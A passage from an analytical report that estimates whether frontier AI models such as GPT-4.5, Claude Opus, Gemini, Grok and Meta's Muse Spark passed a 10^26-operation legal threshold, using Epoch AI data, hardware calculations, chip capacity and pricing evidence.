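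In its analysis of OpenAI's 2024 spending, Epoch AI estimated the size of the cluster and the length of the run because it had more evidence about these than about the number of operations. It identified the site as Microsoft's data center in Goodyear, Arizona, and judged its size from satellite images and an outside estimate. Epoch estimated that 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips ran for 90 to 165 days, probably from May to September 2024. Both ranges run from the 10th to the 90th percentile, so Epoch saw an 80% chance that each contained the true value.

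Epoch used these inputs to calculate a cost, but the hardware formula can also use them to estimate compute. The table gives the results in units of 10^26 operations, assuming 16-bit arithmetic. The middle row uses the geometric midpoints of Epoch's two ranges.

| Cluster and length of run | 15% utilization | 30% | 40% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 chips, 90 days | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
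| 63,000 chips, 122 days | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 3.3 |
| 100,000 chips, 165 days | 2.1 | 4.2 | 5.6 | 7.0 |

With the middle values and 40% utilization, training GPT-4.5 took an estimated 2.6 × 10^26 operations, four times the figure from its scores. At normal utilization, the estimate would fall below the threshold only if the cluster's size and the run's length were both near the bottom of their ranges.

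Utilization is the weakest part of this calculation. Lockwood's *GPT 4.5* quotes a discussion among OpenAI staff about the training. Amin Tootoonchian, the company's chief system architect, said that no single cluster had enough computing power, so OpenAI had to train across several. Links between clusters are slower than links within one, which tends to leave chips idle. A speaker also recalled that the run was at first projected to take around two years, and that this estimate fell as engineers fixed problems during the run. Both remarks suggest that utilization may have been poor, at least in the early months. But if OpenAI used clusters outside Goodyear, it may have had more chips than Epoch counted.

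Tootoonchian also said that OpenAI was "aiming for another 10x jump". Ten times Epoch's estimate for GPT-4 is 2.1 × 10^26, close to the middle of the table. The agreement is encouraging, but developers sometimes include gains from better methods in such multiples. If OpenAI did so here, the number of operations rose less than tenfold.

The likely cost of the run also suggests that GPT-4.5 exceeded 10^26 operations. In *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 cost around $500 million to train and expects that GPT-4.5 cost slightly less. The middle row comes to about 185 million chip-hours, or $370 million at $2 an hour. Elsewhere in the article, Epoch uses a round figure of $200 million for GPT-4.5's pre-training. Even that amount would pay for 1.4 × 10^26 operations at $2 an hour and 40% utilization.

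The prices OpenAI charged are weaker evidence. Lockwood lists GPT-4.5 at $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, 15 and 10 times the prices for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from May 2024. Larger models cost more to run, so a higher price suggests a larger model. If GPT-4.5 had 10 times as many active parameters as GPT-4o and OpenAI trained it on the same number of tokens, training it took 10 times as much compute. Epoch's range for GPT-4o is 1 to 5 × 10^25 operations, so the range for GPT-4.5 would be 1 to 5 × 10^26.

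But prices also depend on profit margins, demand and how efficiently a company runs the model. For example, OpenAI charged half as much for GPT-4o as for GPT-4 Turbo, although Epoch estimates that GPT-4o used about 70% more training compute (see the *Compute-intensive models* table).

The estimate from benchmark scores was low because GPT-4.5 performed poorly for its compute, and imputation assumes typical efficiency. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch, who believes OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller Anthropic model. An error of a factor of four is large, but it is within the interval that Epoch found in its own test of the method.

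GPT-4.5 was therefore probably a frontier model. Epoch's list still gives a figure of 6.4 × 10^25, but this should not be treated as conclusive. If OpenAI finished the run in September 2024, OpenAI may have passed 10^26 operations before xAI did with Grok-3, whose pre-training ended around the start of 2025.

### The Claude Sonnet models

Anthropic has not published the training compute of its Claude models, but it has made a few remarks about their cost. *Compute-intensive models* quotes the best known, by chief executive Dario Amodei, who wrote that Claude 3.5 Sonnet "cost a few $10M's to train". He added that its training did not involve a larger or more expensive model.

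Dividing a training run's cost by the price of a chip-hour gives the number of chip-hours, which the hardware formula converts into operations. At $2 an hour and 40% utilization, every $10 million buys 7.1 × 10^24 operations on H100 chips. A $30 million run would therefore use 2.1 × 10^25 operations, and reaching the threshold would cost about $140 million. At $1.50 an hour and 50% utilization, reaching it would cost $84 million, still more than most people would call a few tens of millions. Only 8-bit arithmetic, which could halve the cost again, would bring it comfortably within the range Amodei described.

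Epoch AI estimated 3.6 × 10^25 operations for Claude 3.5 Sonnet from benchmark scores, and the model's training cost gives the figure some independent support. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, Epoch relied on the training cost alone. Anthropic's comments suggested "a few tens of millions of dollars", which Epoch converted to between 1.1 × 10^25 and 1.0 × 10^26 operations. Its estimate of 3.4 × 10^25 is the geometric midpoint of that range.

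If Anthropic built Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the base of 3.5 Sonnet and the quoted cost covered only the new training, the total counted under the statutes would include the training compute of both models. Epoch's two estimates add up to 7.0 × 10^25 operations, which is still below the threshold but much closer to it. Anthropic has not said whether the models share a base.

The compute figure for Claude Sonnet 4 is less certain. Epoch estimates 5.0 × 10^25 operations, labels the figure speculative, and suggests only that Anthropic may have scaled the model up from 3.5 Sonnet.

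### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 as the larger companion to Sonnet 4. Epoch estimates Opus 4's compute at 1.5 × 10^26 operations, which it also marks as speculative. This is one of the few published estimates that put a closed model above the threshold.

Epoch estimates Opus 4's training compute by comparing the model with others, without measuring Opus 4 itself. It starts from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which it thinks took 1 to 4 × 10^25 operations to train. Opus 4 is larger and later, so Anthropic almost certainly used more compute to train it. Epoch says the scale could be comparable to that of GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, and gives a probable range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 operations.

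Anthropic would have needed 2.5 to 10 times as much compute for Opus 4 as for 3.5 Sonnet to reach 10^26 operations, depending on where Sonnet falls in Epoch's range. A 2.5-fold increase in eleven months would have been ordinary for a leading developer, but a tenfold increase would have been exceptional, though OpenAI attempted one over a longer period between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5.

The single estimate of 1.5 × 10^26 operations is stronger evidence that Claude Opus 4 exceeds the threshold than the range is. The range's geometric midpoint is exactly 10^26, so half of the range lies on each side of the threshold on a logarithmic scale. Based on the published evidence, whether the model exceeds the threshold is about as uncertain as it could be.

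### GPT-5 and the shift to post-training

OpenAI trained each GPT model before GPT-5 with more compute than its predecessor. But in September 2025, a month after GPT-5's release, Epoch AI argued that OpenAI had probably trained it with less compute than GPT-4.5.

For years, developers used about 1% as much compute for post-training as for pre-training. Around September 2024, developers of reasoning models found ways to use much more reinforcement learning productively. Epoch estimates that tripling post-training compute became at least as useful as tripling pre-training compute, and it cost far less because the starting amount was so small. Epoch also roughly estimates that the new techniques let a developer get the same performance with a tenth of the pre-training compute.

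Epoch illustrates this with round numbers. Suppose GPT-4.5 had cost $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train. With the new methods, $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training could match its performance, cutting the total from $202 million to $22 million. Epoch cautions that its estimate of a tenfold saving in pre-training is based on limited data and that the saving varies by benchmark.

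This explains how a smaller model could beat GPT-4.5. But OpenAI could have made an even better model by applying the new methods to GPT-4.5, or by post-training the smaller model until its total compute matched GPT-4.5's. Epoch thinks OpenAI lacked the time. Scaling up reinforcement learning takes many experiments and a large supply of good practice tasks, and each experiment is slower and more expensive on a bigger model. Anthropic's models were also outperforming OpenAI's at coding, and some customers and commentators had been expecting a GPT-5 since late 2023.

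Transformer also cites a shortage of chips as a reason. OpenAI's convention is that each whole number in the GPT series represents a hundredfold increase in scale, which would have taken GPT-5 to about 10^27 operations. Josh You estimated that such a run would need at least 200,000 chips, when OpenAI had around 500,000 in total at the start of 2025 and needed many of them to serve customers and run experiments. He said that committing about half of its chips for three months would have been "pretty irresponsible".

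The shortage is a good reason to doubt that GPT-5 took 10^27 operations, but it is weak evidence that the model fell below the legal threshold, which is ten times lower. At 40% utilization, 100,000 H100s perform 10^26 operations in about a month, and OpenAI could have spared that many. The case for putting GPT-5 below the threshold therefore depends on Epoch's account of OpenAI's choices, which OpenAI hasn't confirmed. Transformer's comparison of the two models relies on Epoch, so it isn't independent support.

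Epoch describes the exact numbers as uncertain and gives no operation count for GPT-5 in the article, but its other figures allow a rough estimate. If OpenAI used a base on the scale of GPT-4o, at 3.8 × 10^25 operations, and post-training added 30%, the highest share Epoch assumed for OpenAI's earlier reasoning models, the total would be 4.9 × 10^25, about half the threshold. If post-training was as large as pre-training, the total would be 7.6 × 10^25. It would reach 10^26 only if, in addition, the base was at the top of Epoch's range for GPT-4o. The size of the base is a guess, though, and a base twice as large would double both totals and put the higher one over the threshold.

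Research experiments and synthetic training data could also complicate the legal count. Epoch thinks OpenAI probably used more compute to develop GPT-5 than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included, because OpenAI's projected spending on research computing rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. On the natural reading of the statutes, those experiments don't count. Epoch also asks whether a smaller model's total should include the compute used to train a larger model that generated training text for it. If OpenAI had used GPT-4.5 this way and a regulator counted that compute, GPT-5 would be above the threshold however much compute its own training used. That reading would be strained, because the rule on later training covers changes to an earlier model, and GPT-4.5 would have been only a source of data. New York also removed its provision on distilled models before the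 act took effect.

The shift to post-training could not keep total compute down for long. Epoch cites an estimate that developers could increase reinforcement learning compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training that starts at 1% of pre-training compute would match it in eight months. Further increases would then take as much compute as increases in pre-training, so post-training would no longer offer gains for little compute. Epoch therefore expected GPT-6 to take more compute than GPT-5, and probably more than GPT-4.5, unless shortages of data or practice tasks prevented it.

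Post-training also matters more for the legal count than it used to. A developer that pre-trains a model with 6 × 10^25 operations and uses as many again for reinforcement learning has trained a frontier model, even though an estimate based on pre-training alone would put the model well below the threshold.

### What the confidence labels mean

Epoch AI gives most entries in its database a confidence label. According to its *Data on AI Models*, a "Confident" figure is accurate within a factor of 3, a "Likely" figure within a factor of 10 and a "Speculative" figure within a factor of 30. These ranges have been 90% intervals since June 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Changelog*, so about one true value in ten should fall outside them.

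The list of large models uses different labels, "high-precision", "low-precision" and "speculative", which do not match the database's one for one. An older copy of the database in *Compute-intensive models* includes six of the high-precision models and marks four as Confident, GLM-4 as Likely and Doubao-pro as Speculative. Of eight low-precision models with a label in that copy, only Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Mistral Large 2 are Likely. The other six, including GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are Speculative. "Low-precision" can therefore mean a factor of 10 or 30, more often 30.

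A label can also exaggerate the uncertainty about compute, because it describes the least certain of three values: training compute, number of parameters and size of the data set. A model with a fairly good compute estimate can have a low-confidence label if someone had to guess its number of parameters.

### From labels to probabilities

With some assumptions, a model's label and compute estimate give a probability that it exceeds the threshold. The errors in these estimates multiply. For example, a chip count may be twice the true figure, or utilization may be half what the estimator assumed. So it is reasonable to treat the logarithm of the true compute as normally distributed around the logarithm of the published estimate. An error of a factor of two is then equally likely in either direction.

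In a normal distribution, 90% of the values lie within 1.645 standard deviations of the center. The probability follows in two steps:

standard deviation = log10(label's factor) ÷ 1.645

probability = Φ(log10(estimate ÷ 10^26) ÷ standard deviation)

Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. Grok-3, for example, has an estimate of 4.64 × 10^26 and a factor of 3. The base-10 logarithm of 3 is 0.477, so the standard deviation is 0.477 ÷ 1.645 = 0.29. The logarithm of 4.64 is 0.667, which puts the estimate 2.3 standard deviations above the threshold. In a bell curve, 98.9% of the area lies below the point 2.3 standard deviations above the mean.

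The table compares the result for each label with any other evidence available. The GPT-4.5 result is based on the assumption that "low-precision" means a factor of 10; a factor of 30 would give 41%. For Llama 4 Behemoth, whose compute was estimated from its size and data, the assumption is that "high-precision" means a factor of 3.

| Model | Estimate (10^26 operations) | Label's factor | Probability from the label | Probability from other evidence |
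|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-3 | 4.64 | 3 | 99% | |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 | 30 | 58% | 50% (Epoch's range) |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.64 | 10 | 37% | 82% to 98% (hardware) |
| Llama 4 Behemoth | 0.52 | 3 | 16% | |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.50 | 30 | 37% | |
| GPT-4o | 0.38 | 30 | 32% | 1% (Epoch's range) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.36 | 30 | 31% | |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.34 | 10 | 22% | 5% (cost) |
| GPT-4 | 0.21 | 30 | 23% | under 1% (Epoch's range) |

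The hardware figures for GPT-4.5 are based on Epoch's ranges for the number of chips and days of training, combined with a range for utilization, with all three treated as independent. Utilization of 30% to 50% gives 98%. Widening the range to 15% to 50%, to allow for trouble with several clusters, gives 82%. Neither figure accounts for the chance that Epoch picked the wrong site. The figures for Claude Opus 4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet are based on treating Epoch's ranges as 90% intervals, although Epoch does not say that they are.

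Epoch did not calculate the middle columns. The probabilities in them are based on the assumptions that the estimates are right on average, which is doubtful for imputed figures, and that estimates for models with the same label are equally uncertain. They also exclude the parts of the legal count that Epoch leaves out of its totals. Including those parts would raise the probabilities slightly.

The Speculative label causes the largest distortion. It gives GPT-4 a 23% chance of having exceeded 10^26 operations, yet the interval that Epoch calculated specifically for GPT-4 ends at 4.4 × 10^25, less than half the threshold. GPT-4o's 32% is just as misleading. Because the label's margin of error is a factor of 30, any estimate between 3.3 × 10^24 and 3 × 10^27 leaves more than a 5% chance that the model is on the other side of the threshold, and almost every large model of 2024 and 2025 falls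 in that range. Claude Sonnet 4's 37% in the table reflects the label's wide margin of error more than any evidence that Anthropic used that much compute.

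## Closed models with no published estimate and what computing capacity implies

For most of the leading closed models released since late 2025, no one has published a compute estimate like those for Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4. The remaining evidence is mostly about how many chips each company could use and when.

### Epoch's database in 2026

Epoch AI still named Grok 4's training run as the largest known, at about 5 × 10^26 operations, a year after xAI released the model. Any estimate Epoch had by then for a 2026 model must therefore have been lower.

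This does not mean that developers stopped building larger models. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) noted that it had limited data on closed frontier models after early 2025. Slow updating does not explain the gap, because Epoch AI generally adds a major model within two weeks of its release. It can estimate a model's training compute only if enough information is public, so a missing figure is not evidence that the model is small.

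### What the largest sites could do

Epoch AI measures data centers in H100-equivalents. According to its *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), it calculates these by dividing each chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers by that of an H100, which is 1.979 × 10^15 operations a second. The GB200, a newer Nvidia chip, counts as 2.53 H100-equivalents.

Epoch AI found that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled about every seven months since August 2024. The table shows what some of the record holders could do if all their chips worked on one training run at 40% utilization. It uses the H100's 16-bit speed, so training in 8-bit could take half as long.

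| Date | Site (user at the time) | H100-equivalents | Days to 10^26 | Operations in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Colossus 1 (xAI) | 100,000 | 29 | 3.1 × 10^26 |
| February 2025 | Colossus 1 (xAI) | 200,000 | 15 | 6.2 × 10^26 |
| June 2025 | New Carlisle (Anthropic) | 300,000 | 10 | 9.2 × 10^26 |
| October 2025 | Fairwater Atlanta (OpenAI, Microsoft) | 370,000 | 8 | 1.1 × 10^27 |
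| December 2025 | New Carlisle (Anthropic) | 470,000 | 6 | 1.4 × 10^27 |
| March 2026 | New Carlisle (Anthropic) | 690,000 | 4 | 2.1 × 10^27 |
| May 2026 | Prometheus (Meta) | 760,000 | 4 | 2.3 × 10^27 |

A 90-day training run is not unusually long. Epoch AI found that training times for the largest language models have grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. It calculates that runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile, because a developer that started later with better chips and methods would get a better result.

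By mid-2025, a company with one of these sites could have passed the 10^26-operation threshold in under two weeks. But no developer can use all its chips for a single training run for long.

### How much capacity goes to final training runs

Developers also need chips to serve their users and to run experiments. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between serving users and R&D, which includes training.

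Most of a company's research spending on compute goes to work other than training the models it releases. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares the estimated cost of final training runs with total research spending on compute at three companies. Final runs took 9.6% at OpenAI in 2024, 12.3% at the Chinese developer Z.ai (Zhipu AI, the maker of GLM) and 22.6% at MiniMax, also Chinese. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and models that the companies never released. The two Chinese companies had disclosed their research spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange.

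These are shares of spending. A final run's share of operations is probably higher, because engineers work hard to keep chips busy during that run and chips sit idle more often during experiments. Denain and Wu also suggest that a company behind the leaders might need fewer experiments because it can learn from what others have tried. MiniMax's higher share fits that idea, but Z.ai's share does not.

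If half of a company's compute goes to research and a tenth of that half goes to final training runs, those runs use 5% of the total. The table applies this share to Epoch AI's estimates of the compute five developers were using at the end of 2025. xAI is now part of SpaceX, and Epoch calls it SpaceXAI.

| Developer | H100-equivalents, December 2025 | 90% interval | Share needed for 10^26 in 90 days | Operations a year from 5% of the chips |
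|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 1.9% | 1.1 × 10^27 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 2.1% | 9.9 × 10^26 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 2.7% | 7.4 × 10^26 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 3.3% | 6.2 × 10^26 |
| xAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 5.3% | 3.8 × 10^26 |

The last two columns again assume 40% utilization and 16-bit arithmetic. Even xAI, with the fewest chips, could perform almost 4 × 10^26 operations a year in final runs. At 20% utilization, it could still perform 1.9 × 10^26.

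The yearly total has to cover every final run, so a developer that pre-trained many separate models could keep each one below the threshold. Releasing many versions of one model would not have that effect, because each version's count includes the operations used to train the shared base model.

The OpenAI figure is the best supported of the five because the company has disclosed its computing capacity in gigawatts of electrical power: 0.2 at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that an H100 draws 1,453 watts, including its share of the surrounding equipment, and a GB200 draws 2,090 watts. One megawatt can therefore power about 690 H100s, or enough GB200s to equal about 1,210 H100s. With OpenAI's likely mix of chips, 1.9 gigawatts would power the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud spending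 gives 1.64 million.

The other figures depend on less direct evidence. The estimate for Anthropic relies mainly on a memo in which OpenAI told investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts of computing capacity. Epoch AI allows for bias in that number and checks it against the size of the Amazon data centers that Anthropic uses. Google and Meta own far more chips than their AI laboratories use, and Epoch AI had to guess how much capacity goes to cloud customers and to recommending ads and posts. The estimate for xAI comes mostly from the two Colossus sites.

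### Testing the capacity argument on earlier models

The capacity argument would have led to some wrong conclusions a year earlier. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2024, OpenAI had about 386,000 H100-equivalents and Anthropic about 209,000. At 40% utilization, they could have passed 10^26 operations in 8 and 14 days, respectively. But Anthropic probably trained Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released two months later, with about a third of the threshold amount. GPT-5 was probably below the threshold too, although OpenAI had even more chips by the time it trained the model.

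Both companies could have trained a larger model and apparently chose not to. Transformer quotes Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, explaining that developers hold back because "you want to be sure that you've algorithmically got the right thing" before paying for a large run. A big pre-training run may waste money if researchers haven't yet settled on a method through experiments.

Crossing the threshold has since come to require a smaller share of the companies' computing capacity. At the end of 2024, a 90-day run of 10^26 operations would have needed 8% of OpenAI's chips and 16% of Anthropic's. A year later, it would have needed 2% and 3%. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. At $2 per chip-hour, 10^26 operations would cost about $139 million, or 0.3% of that.

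So capacity is much stronger evidence that a flagship model exceeds the threshold if the model dates from 2026 rather than early 2025. It is weak evidence for the smaller, cheaper models that the same companies sell, such as Google's Flash series, because developers deliberately keep them small.

Chips that came online in the month of a model's release did not pre-train it, so the relevant figure is the capacity available several months earlier. A new version number also doesn't prove a new pre-training run, since the developer may have reused an old base model.

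### GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra

Of the models in this group, GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing on 3 September 2026, has the most direct evidence. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), OpenAI said the model came from its largest training run ever, on more than 100,000 GPUs at its Stargate site in Texas. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives no operation count.

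Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, identified the chips as Grace Blackwell, the family that includes the GB200. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* quotes Brockman calling Astra "the first run that we've trained on more than 100,000 GPUs". The article also takes Huang's post to mean 100,000 server racks, which can't be right because each rack holds 72 GPUs, and 7.2 million GPUs would be many times what OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

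Epoch AI's data on the Texas site, in Abilene, fits the lower reading. Epoch estimates that the site had the equivalent of 250,000 H100s, or about 99,000 GB200s, from December 2025 until at least late March 2026, and twice that in May. OpenAI has not said how long the run lasted. The table gives the result for 100,000 GB200s using 16-bit arithmetic, in units of 10^26 operations.

| Length of run on 100,000 GB200s | 15% utilization | 30% | 40% | 50% |
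|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 1.0 | 1.9 | 2.6 | 3.2 |
| 60 days | 1.9 | 3.9 | 5.2 | 6.5 |
| 90 days | 2.9 | 5.8 | 7.8 | 9.7 |

Astra would be at the threshold only with a one-month run at very poor utilization (0.97 × 10^26 operations before rounding). One month would be short for a company's largest run, and training partly in 8-bit arithmetic would raise every figure in the table.

The claim that this was OpenAI's largest run also suggests by itself that the run exceeded 10^26 operations, because GPT-4.5 probably did, with a middle estimate of 2.6 × 10^26. If "largest" refers only to the number of chips, the run would still have used more compute than GPT-4.5 unless it was very short.

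There is less evidence on GPT-5.5, which came out in the spring of 2026. According to the CalcSnippets blog post *OpenAI's 10GW Compute Push Is the Kind of Infrastructure Story*, OpenAI said it trained the model on GB200 systems at Abilene. Brockman's remark about Astra implies that GPT-5.5 used no more than 100,000 GPUs. It would have needed far fewer to cross the threshold, since about 13,000 GB200s at 40% utilization can perform 10^26 operations in 90 days.

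The web page *GPT 6* quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying on 12 March 2026, "We are training right now on the first site in Abilene". He expected the resulting model to be the best in the world. The page suggests he meant GPT-6, but he could equally have meant GPT-5.5, which was weeks from release.

The main doubt about GPT-5.5 is whether "trained" includes pre-training. If OpenAI pre-trained a new base model at Abilene, GPT-5.5 almost certainly passed 10^26 operations, but the total could be lower if OpenAI only post-trained an older, smaller base there. The same doubt applies to GPT-5.6 Sol, which Astra replaced and which may share GPT-5.5's base.

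Prices do not help in estimating a closed model's training compute. OpenAI charges $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens for Astra, compared with $75 and $150 for GPT-4.5 at its release. Judging by price, Astra would be the smaller model, but OpenAI describes Astra's training run as the largest it has done.

### Claude Opus 4.5 to 5.5

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and Opus 5.5 in September 2026, with several versions in between. Opus 4 is the starting point for judging them, and its estimated range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 operations is centered on the threshold.

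Outside observers disagree about how often Anthropic has pre-trained a new base model since then. One informal guess is that every version up to Opus 4.8 uses the same base as Opus 4. If that is right and the base took 7 × 10^25 operations, a later version would cross the threshold with another 3 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning. At 15% utilization, 50,000 H100-equivalents could perform those operations in 47 days. That number of chips is about 4% of what Anthropic was using at the end of 2025.

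If Anthropic pre-trained a new base for Opus 4.5, it had enough computing capacity to make it larger than Opus 4's. The site Amazon built for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, reached 300,000 H100-equivalents in June 2025. Anthropic's total rose from about 209,000 to 1.19 million over the year, and would have been roughly half a million at midyear if it grew at a constant percentage rate. Five percent of that midyear capacity could perform 3.1 × 10^26 operations in a year.

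Either way, the later Opus models are more likely than Opus 4 to be above the threshold. The exception would be if better methods let Anthropic replace the old base model with a smaller one, as OpenAI seems to have done when it followed GPT-4.5 with GPT-5. This is most plausible for Opus 4.5, which Anthropic trained when its computing capacity was tightest. It had more capacity by the time it trained Opus 5 and 5.5. New Carlisle had grown to 690,000 H100-equivalents by March 2026, and Epoch AI reports that Anthropic had also agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 from xAI.

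### Informal estimates for Claude Mythos

Mythos is Anthropic's larger class of model, which it first presented in April 2026. Several people who follow the chip supply have posted estimates of its training compute online, mostly near 10^27 operations, or ten times the threshold. These are informal calculations without access to Anthropic's figures. The most detailed one makes the following assumptions:

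1. At the end of 2025, each leading developer had 1 to 2 gigawatts of computing capacity for its own use.
2. It used about 300 megawatts of this for its largest pre-training run, which is enough for 200,000 H100s or 300,000 of Amazon's Trainium2 chips.
3. The run lasted three months, in 8-bit arithmetic, at 40% utilization.

The hardware formula then gives:

200,000 chips × 1.979 × 10^15 operations a second × 0.40 × 7.9 million seconds ≈ 1.3 × 10^27

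This is an estimate of how much computing a leading developer could put into a model in 2026. Its author thinks that Mythos 5 probably used that much and that GPT-5.5 possibly did. Another commentator first estimated about 10^27 operations for Mythos, then lowered the figure to 5 × 10^26.

The assumed share of Anthropic's chips is reasonable because it is close to the 5% implied by OpenAI's spending. Using 200,000 H100-equivalents for a quarter of a year is the same as using 50,000 for the whole year, or 4.2% of Anthropic's total at the end of 2025.

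The assumed amount of data is more doubtful. The author calculates that a model would need about 1.3 trillion active parameters and 160 trillion training tokens to use 1.3 × 10^27 operations efficiently. DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens. Training a model with 1.3 trillion active parameters on that many tokens would have taken 2.6 × 10^26 operations, a fifth of the estimate.

The method gives 2 × 10^26 operations for a large run on the hardware of late 2023 and early 2024, which the author connects with GPT-4o. Epoch's estimate for GPT-4o is 3.8 × 10^25, about five times lower. If the figure for Mythos is too high by the same factor, the true total is about 2.5 × 10^26.

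Prices allow another rough comparison. Mythos 5 costs $10 per million input tokens, twice as much as Opus 4.6. Prices from one company a few months apart are easier to compare than OpenAI's prices for GPT-4.5 and Astra, though profit margins can still differ. If Mythos has twice as many active parameters as the Opus models and Anthropic increased the training data in proportion, its training took four times as much compute. Four times the range for Opus 4 is 2 to 8 × 10^26 operations.

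Each of these corrections lowers the estimate, but it would take several together to bring it below 10^26. For example, a run on 200,000 H100s would come out at the threshold if it lasted only 30 days, ran at 20% utilization and used 16-bit arithmetic.

Anthropic released Fable 5 alongside Mythos 5 in June 2026 and Fable 5.1 in September. The evidence on Mythos applies to the Fable models only if they share its base model, which cannot be inferred from their names.

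### Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 4 Argon

Google's models are hard to judge because the company has so much computing capacity and uses it for so many things. It owned about five million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, around a quarter of the world total, according to Epoch AI. About half of its machine-learning compute went to Google Cloud, which includes business customers' use of Gemini. Epoch guesses that Google DeepMind, the laboratory that develops Gemini, used slightly under half, with a 90% interval of 1.0 to 2.5 million H100-equivalents. Even at the low end, a training run ten times the threshold would have taken about a month on all of those chips.

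Gemini 2.5 Pro, from March 2025, is the oldest of these models and the one whose status is least certain. Epoch AI lists it as likely above 10^25 operations, which leaves open whether it passed 10^26. The largest Google site in Epoch's data had 80,000 H100-equivalents at that time, enough to perform 10^26 operations in 37 days. OpenAI had already trained GPT-4.5 across several clusters, so Google may also have been able to use more than one site.

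An informal estimate puts the preceding Gemini 2.0 generation at 6 to 9 × 10^26 operations. It assumes that Google used two or three clusters, each with 100,000 of its own TPU chips, and its author was unsure whether the result of such a run was ever released as Gemini 2.0 Pro. Like the calculation from Epoch's data, it shows what Google could have done. Rival models released a month before Gemini 2.5 Pro do not show whether it exceeded the threshold. Grok-3 and GPT-4.5 probably did, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet was probably well below it, so a developer could compete at that time without a run above the threshold.

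The argument is stronger for Gemini 3 Pro, released in late 2025, and its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro. Google's site at New Albany, Ohio, had 110,000 H100-equivalents in June 2025, enough to perform 10^26 operations in 27 days, and reached 210,000 in October. For Gemini 4 Argon, which Google announced on 30 September 2026, the company could also draw on its site at Pryor, Oklahoma, which had 310,000 H100-equivalents by May. A new generation number and a position above the rest of the range suggest, but don't prove, a new pre-training run, and capacity alone doesn't show how large any such run was.

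Google designs its Flash models to be fast and cheap, so Gemini 3.8 Flash could have taken fewer operations to train than Gemini 2.5 Pro, even though it is much more capable.

### Grok 4.5 to 4.7

xAI's recent models follow Grok 4, which took about 5 × 10^26 operations. If xAI built Grok 4.5, 4.6 or 4.7 on the same base, the model is above the threshold for the same reasons that Grok 4 is.

xAI may also have trained new bases. According to informal accounts, Musk said that the company was training models with 6 and 10 trillion parameters at Colossus 2, and that Grok 4.20, a release before Grok 4.5, had 500 billion. These are total parameters, while the compute formula needs active ones. The table assumes that 5% are active, which is at the high end for DeepSeek's and Moonshot's models.

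| Total parameters | Active at 5% | Tokens needed for 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| 500 billion | 25 billion | 667 trillion |
| 6 trillion | 300 billion | 56 trillion |
| 10 trillion | 500 billion | 33 trillion |

A 10-trillion-parameter model would reach the threshold with about as much data as DeepSeek used, and a 6-trillion-parameter model would need 1.7 times as much. xAI could plausibly have used that much, since Transformer says that the company pre-trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model. A new 500-billion-parameter model would almost certainly use fewer than 10^26 operations in pre-training. Whether Grok 4.5 to 4.7 exceed the threshold therefore depends on which of these base models xAI used.

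xAI had enough chips to pass the 10^26 threshold within weeks, even after renting Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic. Colossus 2 had 280,000 H100-equivalents in October 2025 and 560,000 in April 2026, according to Epoch AI.

### Muse Spark

Meta released Muse Spark in April 2026 as the first model from Meta Superintelligence Labs, a division it set up in 2025. The model before it, Llama 4 Behemoth, would have used about half as many operations as the threshold, and Meta never released it. Meta's earlier models are therefore less helpful for estimating Muse Spark's training computation than xAI's and Anthropic's earlier models are for estimating theirs.

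Meta's largest site, Prometheus, grew too late to be strong evidence. Epoch AI puts it at 92,000 H100-equivalents in October 2025 and 410,000 in mid-January 2026, less than three months before the release. Across all its sites, Meta had about 2.3 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, but a large part of them ran the systems that choose ads and posts. Outside estimates split the chips about evenly between those systems and the AI laboratory in mid-2025, and Epoch AI thinks the laboratory's share may have grown after that.

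The laboratory could have trained a model above 10^26 operations using 3% of its chips for 90 days. But this was its first model, and a new team may prefer to test its methods on a smaller model before paying for a large run.

### How likely each family is to exceed the threshold

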